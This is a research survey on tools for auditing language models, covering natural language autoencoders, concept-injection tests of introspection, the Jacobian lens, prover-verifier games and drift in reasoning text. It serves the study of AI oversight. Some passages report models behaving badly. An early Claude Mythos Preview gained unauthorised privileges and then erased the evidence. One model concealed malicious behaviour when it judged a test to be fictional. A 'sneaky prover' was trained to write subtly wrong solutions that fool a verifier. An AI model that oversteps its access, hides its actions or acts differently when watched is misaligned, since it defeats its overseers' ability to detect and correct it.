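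One weakness of the experiment is that Denamganaï treated the verbaliser's own description as true and made the rival by adding content absent from the conversation. The verbaliser's descriptions often contain false claims too, so some comparisons may have been between two partly false descriptions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues for judging each claim separately, which would avoid treating a whole description as true or false.

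### Naming an influence without its effect

An auditor often wants to know whether something in the prompt changed a model's answer. Sood tested this in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*, using two released autoencoders, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. The models answered opinion questions with and without an influence, such as a statement that most people had chosen option C. Sood counted a model as swayed if it switched to the suggested answer when the influence was present.

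Sood then trained a simple classifier on the words in the descriptions. For questions from an international opinion survey, it achieved these AUC scores (0.5 is guessing):

| What the classifier had to predict | AUC |
|---|---|
| The model's answer | at least 0.98 |
| The answer that the influence favoured | 0.81 to 0.92, where measurable |
| Whether the influence had changed the answer | 0.58 to 0.60 |

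The descriptions contained plenty of information about the influence and the answer, but little about the connection between them. The model's answer alone predicted whether the influence had changed it just as well as the descriptions did.

The activations contained some of the information missing from the descriptions. When the influence was a statement about what most people had chosen, a linear classifier trained on Qwen's activations scored 0.86, compared with 0.58 for the descriptions. When the influence was a personal profile with a stated preference, the gap was much smaller (0.68 compared with 0.60). The classifier had an advantage because Sood trained it for this question, whereas the verbaliser had to describe the activation in general. The descriptions scored 0.83 to 0.92 on another dataset, but that dataset contained only 32 distinct claims, so the repeated wording may have made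 the task easier.

Sood suspects that the training never rewarded the verbaliser for describing this connection. To test this, Sood added to each description a sentence stating whether the influence had changed the answer. True sentences improved the reconstruction no more than false ones. This fits the theory, but the reconstructor may also have failed to use the sentences because its training had included few like them.

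In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the right answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. A language model read the autoencoder's description of Qwen's internal state and judged whether the square had caused Qwen's mistake. Its judgements improved during the first 100 training steps, but after that neither longer training nor a better autoencoder helped.

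Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. They cite an August 2026 study by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, in which several activation-based methods, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. However, Sood's linear classifier shows that activations do contain such information in at least one setting.

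### Later audits and attempted repairs

Anthropic has continued to use autoencoders in its audits. Bazzani and Mossing report that, during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, autoencoders helped researchers find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, found a way to gain unauthorised privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The autoencoders described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Researchers could already see the removal in the transcript, so the description added only a motive, the hardest kind of claim to check.

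Bazzani and Mossing found better evidence that descriptions can add something by running tests with known answers. They asked Qwen3-8B for a blogger's age group, the period of an old book, and the native language of someone writing in English. For almost every wording of the questions, Qwen did better with descriptions of its activations than with the text. Repeating the text could not produce this improvement, so the descriptions brought out information that Qwen could detect but couldn't report. That information was not privileged in the strict sense, though, because Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

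The autoencoders can also help with models that other researchers have fine-tuned. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* applied them to the difference between a secret-word model's activations and the original model's. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models, and reinforcement learning on such differences improved the results even for models left out of that training.

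Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by adding a reward, with a language model rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims, mainly by becoming vague. For example, its description of an announcement for a university's Korean programme began "Academic event or presentation announcement". Using the reward only for a final 50 steps made the claims more accurate with little increase in vagueness.

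Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead, because they had found that the usual loss can fail to reward an informative description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). A description that correctly calls it "horizontal" rules out the last two. If the reconstructor then guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, or 2 on average. Without the description, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the description doesn't reduce the average loss.

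In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also sees a copy of the activation with random noise added, and uses the description to help remove the noise. Knowing that the activation is horizontal now helps, because it rules out vertical directions that the noisy copy might resemble. The descriptions stayed about as useful, and fewer of their claims lacked support:

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, usual method | Flow-NLA |
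|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Most claims still failed the check, and language models did the judging.

Longer training can even make descriptions less useful for an audit. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, reconstruction kept improving after the first 100 training steps, but the descriptions became worse at naming the technique Qwen had used for a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser had replaced this information with details that reduced the loss more. An auditor would therefore need to choose when to stop training by testing the descriptions on tasks like the audit, instead of picking the version with the highest FVE.

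Computation also limits what an audit can cover. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation, and they consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average of several neighbouring activations. This worked well when Qwen had invented a result over a whole passage, because the evidence was present throughout, but badly for secret words. The descriptions mentioned those mostly at the very start of a reply, so averaging diluted them.

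## Models that report on their own internal states

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders both use a second model to describe the first. Asking the first model about its own state would be simpler, but the answer could be a confabulation, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the one. Researchers could show that account was false only by working out how Haiku really added. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, avoided this difficulty by making a known change to a model's activations, then asking the model whether it noticed anything.

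### Concept injection

The technique, called concept injection, is a form of steering. To find a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. If **a** is the recorded activation, **ā** the average, **h** the activation that he wants to change and α the strength, then

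**v** = **a** − **ā**

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

If each activation had only two numbers, "bread" might give (4, 1) and the average word (1, 1), so **v** would be (3, 0). Injecting **v** at strength 2 would add (6, 0) at the chosen layer.

The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials. The model is then asked whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins just before this question and continues while the model replies.

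A reply counts as a success only if it is coherent, claims to detect a thought, and names the right concept. The claim must also come before or alongside the first mention of the concept, because the injected vector makes the model more likely to mention the concept anyway. A model that had already written a sentence about bread, for example, could infer the injected thought from its own reply.

Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the study, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model, and of the four strengths tried (1, 2, 4 and 8), 2 and 4 worked best. Injections at later layers sometimes led Opus to mention the concept without recognising it as an injected thought. Anthropic's production models made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection.

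The 20 per cent rate is the highest from many settings, each tested in 50 trials, so it may be partly luck, but a reworded prompt gave a similar 18 per cent. At these rates, a "yes" is much more informative than a "no". Suppose a model recognises 20 of 100 injections and makes no false claims in 100 trials without an injection. All 20 of its "yes" answers are right, but 80 of its 180 "no" answers are wrong.

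To check whether the vectors simply made Opus more inclined to say yes to anything, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The share of "yes" answers did not rise. Vectors in random directions had to be larger to have any effect, and even then Opus reported them in only 9 of 100 trials.

### Why it helps to know the cause

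In concept injection, the researcher knows which concept they injected and when, so they can check whether the model's report is correct. They can also leave out the injection to see whether the report depends on it. Explanations of ordinary answers are harder to check because nobody knows the true reasons for those answers.

The concept also appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model can't get it from there. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), other tests of self-report have failed to rule out that the model gets its answer from the prompt. In one such test, by Ji-An and colleagues, a classifier sorted sentences into two groups by the model's activations. The model saw some sentences with their group labels and then labeled new ones well. But the sentences described good and bad conduct, and the groups largely followed that distinction, so a model could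 succeed by judging the conduct. When Singh and colleagues trained the classifier on shuffled labels, the groups still depended on the activations but no longer on the conduct. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

Knowing the cause can also expose a false explanation. Lindsey asked Opus which word came to mind when it read a sentence, for example one about a crooked painting, but wrote an unrelated reply himself, such as "bread". When he asked whether Opus had meant to say that, it usually replied that the word was an accident. He then repeated the experiment, this time injecting a "bread" vector into the activations for the sentence, before the reply. Opus now often accepted the word as its own and, like the shoppers who chose stockings by position, made up a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the cause. Injecting the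 vector after the reply did not have this effect, so Opus's judgement seems to depend on its activations before the word appeared.

Concept injection checks only a small part of what a model reports. When Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, Opus reported a thought related to loudness or shouting, which matched the injected concept. It also called the thought "overly intense", but the experiment doesn't show whether that was true. Injection is also unlike anything in a model's training, so a model that can report an injected concept may still be unable to report why it refused a loan.

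### Noticing a change without knowing what changed

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. They counted only coherent replies and replies in which the model denied having thoughts at all. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect a thought in 53.9 per cent of the injection trials and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7 per cent. Neither model claimed to detect a thought in the trials without an injection, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The models named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9 per cent of the time for Qwen and 12.9 per cent for Llama.

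The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Qwen guessed "apple" in 74.8 per cent of the 4,733 cases where it named a wrong concept, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. They argue that when a model names the right concept, it does so because the injection keeps pushing it to talk about that concept.

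Two further experiments with Qwen support this explanation. When the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, Qwen noticed it about as often as before, but at the later layers it mentioned the concept much less. Qwen also typically said "apple" about 12 words into a reply, but took about 15 to 43 words to say the right word, depending on the layer. If Qwen had recognised the concept when it noticed the injection, the right word should have come just as early.

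In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) present evidence that models can access some of the content of their internal states. They injected a concept into the model's internal states only while it processed earlier text, then asked it to pick the concept from a list of nine. Always choosing correctly would convey about 3.2 bits of information (log₂ 9), and guessing would convey none. The model's choices conveyed between 0.52 and 1.66 bits in all 24 versions of the experiment. Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection could leave the model more likely to choose a particular word, which could produce the same results without the model recognising the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that a general signal that something is wrong, together with a lasting trace of the concept, could explain how the model both notices the injection and names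 the concept.

Even the claims to have noticed something need careful controls. At many layers, injecting a thought made Qwen as likely to say that *another* model had received one as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, it said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injected thought in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so the controls don't account for the whole effect.

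Smaller models may not pass such controls. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it detected a thought and, separately, whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3, then measured how far each injection moved the model towards "yes" or "no". Across layers and injection strengths, the shifts on the two questions were almost perfectly correlated (0.999). An appendix interprets the results as evidence of genuine detection, because the answers to the arithmetic question did not lean towards "yes" on average. The correlation suggests the opposite to me, since an injection that shifts both answers together is not evidence that the model detects thoughts in particular.

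### Unusual text and unusual activations

Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injection from a strange prompt. They added trials with no injection, where the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, with few false claims on ordinary trials. But when the models had to choose between an injected thought and no intervention, they often labelled the obsession prompt an injected thought.

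That mistake is understandable, because neither option describes the obsession prompt. But even when given the right option, manipulation through text, the models couldn't distinguish it from injection. Llama mostly chose injection, and Qwen mostly chose no intervention. A general sensitivity to anything unusual would explain these results.

I think this does more to weaken the claim that models know someone has altered their activations than the claim that they can detect an internal change. On Lindsey's injection trials the text was ordinary, so whatever the model detected must have come from the injection. But Singh and colleagues point out that a program could reliably report "my activations were altered" by checking whether their overall size exceeded a threshold, without representing anything about its own state or thoughts. They add that behaviour alone can't settle whether a language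 model does more than this, so researchers also have to study the mechanism.

Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, examined how Google's Gemma3-27B reports injected concepts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They found features soon after the injection point that responded to changes in many different directions. These features suppressed later-layer features that made the model answer "no" by default. Naming the concept depended mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

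Gemma's detection of injected concepts can't all be explained by some concept vectors happening to point towards "yes", although one direction did explain a substantial part of it. Macar and colleagues tested this by pairing concepts that Gemma often noticed and injecting the difference between them in each direction. If a single "yes" direction explained all of the detection, two opposite injections could not both lead Gemma to report a thought, but both did in 23.3 per cent of the pairs.

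### Trained denials

Models may detect more than they report. A method called the logit lens takes a model's final step, which turns activations into word scores, and applies it to the middle layers. Lederman and Mahowald used it on injection trials where the model had answered "no". The odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers suppressed the "yes". On simple questions whose answer is no, injection lowered the odds of "yes", so a general bias toward "yes" doesn't explain the rise.

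Training a model to behave as an assistant affects both whether it detects injected thoughts and whether it denies detecting them. Before such training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not one had been injected. Macar and colleagues also tested OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers released copies from several stages of training. Training on good answers alone was not enough for it to distinguish trials with an injection from those without, and it first did so after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

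The finished Gemma model detected 10.8 per cent of injections at a moderate strength. When the researchers removed the direction in its activations that drives refusals, detection rose to 63.8 per cent, but false claims also rose, from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They suspect that Gemma learned to deny having thoughts when it learned to refuse requests. Adding a single trained vector raised detection more, by 75 percentage points for concepts left out of the training, and did not increase false claims. A model's denial that anything is unusual may therefore reflect how its developers trained it to talk about itself.

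Models may also report some states more readily than others. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a state associated with pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour and could still be read from the activations where the model formed its answer. But however the question was asked, the model reported the state no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one difference of 2.2 percentage points. The model could be trained to name the state without error, so the information was available, but the model didn't normally use it in its reports.

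### Training models to explain themselves

If a model has information about its own processing that it doesn't report, training might teach it to. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first posted in November 2025, trained models to answer three kinds of question about a target model. Researchers could establish the right answers separately:

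| Question | How the researchers got the right answer |
|---|---|
| What kind of text activates this feature? | Existing descriptions on Neuronpedia |
| How would the output change if an activation from another sentence replaced this one? | Replacing the activation and running the model |
| How would the answer change without the hint? | Removing the hint and running the model |

For the second kind, the target might receive "Paris is the capital of" with a list of possible answers. The researchers replace one of its activations with the matching one from "Rome is the capital of" and record whether its answer changes from "France" to "Italy". The model being trained, called the explainer, receives the sentence and the new activation, and learns to predict the result. For the third, the target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with "Hint: The answer is B", and the explainer predicts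 what the target would answer without the hint.

The explainer starts as a copy of the target or as a different model. Li and colleagues wanted to test for privileged access, meaning that a model can explain itself better than another model could from the same evidence. The table gives the share of completely correct predictions for the second and third questions:

| Target model | Question | Explained by a copy of itself | Explained by the other model |
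|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Replaced activation | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Replaced activation | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Removed hint | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Removed hint | 63.8% | 56.7% |

The copies did better in every case. Each of the two models did best on itself, so the difference isn't due to one being a better explainer overall. Training was also essential. Without it, Qwen3-8B got only 8.9 per cent of the hint questions about itself right. The results with training are encouraging after the experiments in which reasoning models used hints without mentioning them. But here the models were asked directly about the hint, and an auditor often won't know what to ask about.

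For feature descriptions, the researchers compared more explainers. They all described features of Llama-3.1-8B, and a language model judged how well the descriptions matched the existing ones on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also had the explainers describe whole activations from ordinary text and scored the descriptions by simulation, as OpenAI did for neurons, with correlations multiplied by 100:

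| Explainer | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The copy did better than the much larger 70-billion-weight model on both measures. On whole activations, even the untrained copy beat the larger model and Qwen, although the copy had five attempts. The copy also learned quickly. With 0.8 per cent of the training data, it reached 71 per cent of its final score for matching the existing descriptions, while Qwen reached 35 per cent.

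The existing descriptions used as references were often wrong. The researchers inspected 100 of the explainer's descriptions that had scored zero and judged the explainer to be at fault in fewer than half. The most common problem was a poor reference description. In one case, the reference was "technical terms", but the explainer had correctly identified phrases that draw a contrast, such as "rather than".

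### How privileged the access is

Closely related models described Llama-3.1-8B's features about as well as its own copy did, so the advantage isn't unique to the model itself. One of them, Llama-3-8B, has the same architecture and very similar training, and its activations closely resemble those of Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma-2-9B, the version trained to follow instructions did better than a copy of the model itself, scoring 57.1 compared with 43.5.

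Much of the other models' disadvantage may come from having to read unfamiliar activations. The 70-billion-weight model uses longer lists of numbers, so the researchers added a component to convert the target's activations to that model's format. When this component started from random values, the large model scored only 12.6 on whole activations. Training the component beforehand to match the two models' activations raised the score to 33.8. A better conversion might narrow the gap further, so these results don't rule out a stronger model doing as well.

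Another doubt is that an explainer can answer many of the questions about replaced activations without seeing the new activation. When Li and colleagues trained a Qwen explainer without it, the explainer still got 59.9 per cent right, compared with 64.0 per cent with it. Even the lower score was better than Llama's with the activation. A copy of Qwen can process the sentence as Qwen would and work out its original answer, which is still correct in about half the cases because the replacement doesn't change the answer. This is useful self-knowledge, but a model can have it without observing its internal state.

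*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that other research on privileged access gives mixed results. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations, and it predicted that behaviour better than a second model trained on records of it. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's judgements matched its own word probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

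Plunkett and colleagues tried a task much like the one in which people chose between homes or films. They trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes, and it could then report the weights accurately without seeing its choices. Because the weights were random, the model could not have guessed them from common sense. But Singh and colleagues note that the model could be recalling facts about itself that it stored during training, instead of observing its decisions as it makes them.

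Li and colleagues' explainers also differ from a model that reports on itself in conversation. Training changes the explainer but not the target, so the two are no longer the same model. An auditor could use such an explainer to generate hypotheses quickly, but would still have to test the important ones on the target, as Li and colleagues recommend.

### The Jacobian lens

All these experiments depend on a model's answers to questions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) instead looks for internal content that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how an activation affects the words a model may produce now or later.

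It uses derivatives, like the gradient maps for images. For each layer ℓ, the researchers measure how a small change in the activation *h*(ℓ, *t*) at position *t* changes the final layer's activation at that position and at every later position *t*′. They average the results over positions and 1,000 prompts:

*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

*J*(ℓ) is a table of numbers, known in mathematics as a Jacobian matrix, that converts an activation at layer ℓ into its typical effect on the final layer. The model's usual last step, *W*, then turns this effect into a score for every token:

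lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* × norm(*J*(ℓ) × *h*))

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities form a short list of words that describes the activation. The logit lens skips *J*(ℓ) and treats every layer as if it used the same format as the last one, so it gives unreadable results in earlier layers.

Averaging over many prompts separates a general tendency to say a word from an effect that depends on one prompt. Suppose a small push in one direction changes the score for "spider" by 1, 2 and 3 in three prompts. The average is 2, so the lens links that direction to "spider". If a push in another direction changes the score by 6, −3 and −3, the average is 0, so the lens doesn't link that direction to "spider" despite its large effect in the first prompt.

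When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting deeply, its reply contained only the count. In the middle layers, the lens listed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. In safety tests, the lens sometimes listed "fake" and "fictional", much as the autoencoders' descriptions of Opus 4.6 mentioned a constructed scenario. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that it had otherwise concealed. This suggests that the words corresponded to something that affected the model's choices.

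### What the J-space includes and leaves out

The lens assigns each token a direction at each layer. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so mixtures of all these directions could probably produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to activations that can be built from a small number of token directions in positive amounts. They describe the exact number of directions as somewhat arbitrary.

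The researchers report that most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. They conclude that the model can report and deliberately reason with a small part of its internal content, while much of the rest operates automatically. This fits Haiku's false account of how it did addition, though only loosely, because that experiment didn't use the lens.

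The evidence linking these directions to reasoning is more informative than the evidence linking them to speech. Gurnee and colleagues chose the directions because they tend to lead to words, so the model's ability to put them into words is expected. Their role in reasoning was not a criterion. Still, almost any damage would probably affect hard tasks first, so suppressing the directions supports a link with reasoning only if removing an equally large part of the activations from elsewhere does less harm.

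A training experiment gives stronger support, because changing what the model was ready to say also changed what it did. Researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they had never trained that behaviour directly. After training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens during the uninterrupted tasks, and removing those representations largely reversed the improvement.

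The J-space does not capture everything a model can report, however. The basic lens covers only concepts that have a single token, so it can miss something the model could easily express in a phrase, although the researchers describe extensions for longer expressions. It also considers only small changes and averages their effects, so a representation that leads to a report in one unusual situation could be absent from the list. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete.

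A fixed calculation produces the lens's word lists, so they can't contain invented details the way an autoencoder's descriptions can, but they leave more for the reader to interpret. In one safety test, the lens listed "panic". That word alone doesn't show whether the model represented its own situation as alarming or represented a character who was panicking. Chalmers objects to relying on a list of active concepts for this reason.

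Outsiders can test the lens on models whose weights are public, and Neuronpedia already displays its results for some of them. Researchers could also combine the lens with concept injection. They would inject some concepts that the lens places inside the J-space and some that it places outside, at strengths that change the model's behaviour equally, and compare how often the model names each group. If the J-space contains what a model can report, the model should name the concepts inside it far more often.

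## Whether people can read and check what a model writes

The Jacobian lens gives its user a list of single words, but most people who check a model's work read its sentences. They need to follow the text and notice mistakes. Training can make this harder when it rewards only correct answers and not clear writing.

### Training a model to be checkable

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues measured this effect at OpenAI and tried to prevent it in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct were slower and less accurate than with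 solutions from before this training. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), says they made nearly twice as many errors.

The remedy is a game between two models. A large one, the prover, writes solutions, and a small one, the verifier, scores how likely each is to be correct. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. It stands in for a person who knows less than the model they are checking. The prover's prompt assigns it one of two roles. As the helpful prover, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as the sneaky prover, it should write incorrect ones that do. Each round of training has two steps:

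1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to convince this verifier in both roles.

Training then resets both models to their original weights and adds the sneaky prover's latest tricks to the next verifier's training examples. Those tricks should therefore stop working, so the sneaky prover has to find subtler ones.

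The prover's reward depends on how far a solution's score is above the average for that problem. A solution at or below the average earns −1. Above the average, the helpful prover gains the difference if the solution is correct and loses it if not, and the sneaky prover's rewards are the reverse. With invented scores that average 2, the rewards would be:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
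|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 5 | 3 | −3 |
| Wrong, with a subtle mistake | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Correct but garbled | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, with an obvious mistake | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The third row is what favours readable text. A correct solution that the verifier can't follow earns no more than a wrong one.

The sneaky prover's mistakes did become harder to spot. In a first-round example, it claimed that 5 times 9 is 36. A third-round example involved painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covered 400 square feet per gallon. The prover divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons instead of three. Every later step followed correctly from that mistake.

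### What the game gained and what it cost

By the end of the game, the helpful prover was much more accurate than the original model, and people could judge its solutions about as well as the original model's. According to OpenAI, the game improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60 per cent for the game and 80 per cent for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference in accuracy a legibility tax.

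The main human study was fairly large, with 75 people and 15,983 judgements, and each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The evidence that the sneaky prover's later solutions also fooled people is much weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their judgements.

The size of the verifier also mattered. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation made training unstable and the solutions poor. One with as much computation as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they had not tuned the settings for each size.

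The method needs problems with known answers, because both models' training depends on knowing which solutions are correct. Grade-school maths has many such problems, but legal advice and company plans often have no known correct answer. Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether a model that learns to write readably on one subject also does so on others. Some conclusions, such as whose face is in a photograph, are also hard to justify in words.

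Even where the game works, it rewards solutions that a reader can check, whether or not they describe how the model found its answer. Kirchner and colleagues also make this distinction. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of carrying the one would do well in such a game, because every step is clear and correct. Haiku added in a different way, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the sum is right.

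### A separate translator

The legibility tax may arise partly because the prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same solution. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to turn the result into a readable proof.

Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. Their solver was right on 57.0 per cent of test problems, and the translator's proofs gave the right answer on 56.9 per cent. Their version of the original game reached only 22.3 per cent, which they suspect was partly because its prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. The translator kept the solver's accuracy, but Kim and Lee did not ask people to read the proofs, so they did not show that it made the solutions easier to check.

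Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, and the answers matched 99.8 per cent of the time. This definition doesn't require the translator to report how the solver reached its answer, so a translator could discard the solver's reasoning, write a new proof of the same answer and still count as faithful.

Other researchers have used weaker models to measure readability without training for it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two small models longer and longer portions of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often they reached the right answer. The main score is the average of these success rates over all portions. If a small model was right 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the time after reading a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the text, the score would be 60 per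 cent.

They scored 84,396 texts from 12 models this way. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but came 11th for helping the small ones. The abstract's claim that the best-performing models rank lowest is too strong, because Kimi-K2-Thinking was third for accuracy and first for helping the small models. Overall, more accurate models were somewhat worse at helping them (a correlation of −0.39). The rankings stayed similar when the researchers left out every portion that contained the answer, which a small model could have just copied if it appeared early in the text.

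### Reasoning text that becomes hard to read

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a close successor to Kirchner and colleagues' correctness-only model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero entirely by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. Its score on AIME, a maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

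For the later R1 model, DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

For example, if 900 of 1,000 words are in English, the reward is 0.9. To see how this reward affects performance, DeepSeek trained a model with 7 billion weights with and without it. The reward kept the language consistent, whereas the model trained without it mixed languages more and more. With the reward, the model did about as well in maths and slightly worse in coding.

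Text in one language can still be hard to follow. In September 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported odd vocabulary in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a sample that METR found while evaluating GPT-5. It includes the fragments "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed by an ordinary note that the final code comes next. A milder version of the problem affects the text users see. The paper cites a program that translates the style of Anthropic's Claude models into plain English, turning "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge".

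Reinforcement learning can let the wording of a model's reasoning drift, because a reward for the final answer doesn't directly constrain that wording. Training on written examples limits the drift, because the model has to imitate the text as well as the answer. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning caused more drift than training on examples when the task required something new from the model. Separate training runs from the same model and data also led to different habits of wording, so even a model trained on the same tasks might not be able to read another's reasoning.

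Sullivan and Koller also present a proof that developers can't limit drift without limiting performance. They define drift as

drift = average over prompts of Σ *P*(*z*, *y*) ln(*P*(*z*, *y*) / *π*(*z*, *y*))

where *P* is the probability that a person would write the reasoning *z* and the answer *y*, and *π* is the probability that the model would. This definition includes the answer, so a model can drift without changing its reasoning. Suppose that people answer a question correctly 90 per cent of the time, whatever they write first. A model that writes exactly the same reasoning but answers correctly 99 per cent of the time has a drift of

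0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.01) ≈ 0.14

At 99.99 per cent the drift is about 0.60, and it grows without limit as the errors disappear.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers alone can produce the drift, but argue that if a model wrote people's mistaken reasoning on problems too hard for people and then gave right answers, it would have changed what the reasoning meant. But a model could instead reach them through a new argument in ordinary English. Sullivan and Koller don't establish how much drift a useful level of performance requires, so their proof doesn't show that readable reasoning has to be much less effective. DeepSeek's small loss in coding performance is more direct evidence of how much effectiveness is lost, although its reward tested only which language the words were in, not whether they made sense.

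### Removing the unreadable part

An unreadable passage has at least three possible explanations. The model may be recording intermediate results in a shorthand that it can use but people can't read. The passage could also be a leftover of training, since a reward for a correct answer reinforces everything the model wrote before it, including odd words that contributed nothing. Or it could be noise, because models pick tokens partly at random and one unlikely choice can lead to several more.

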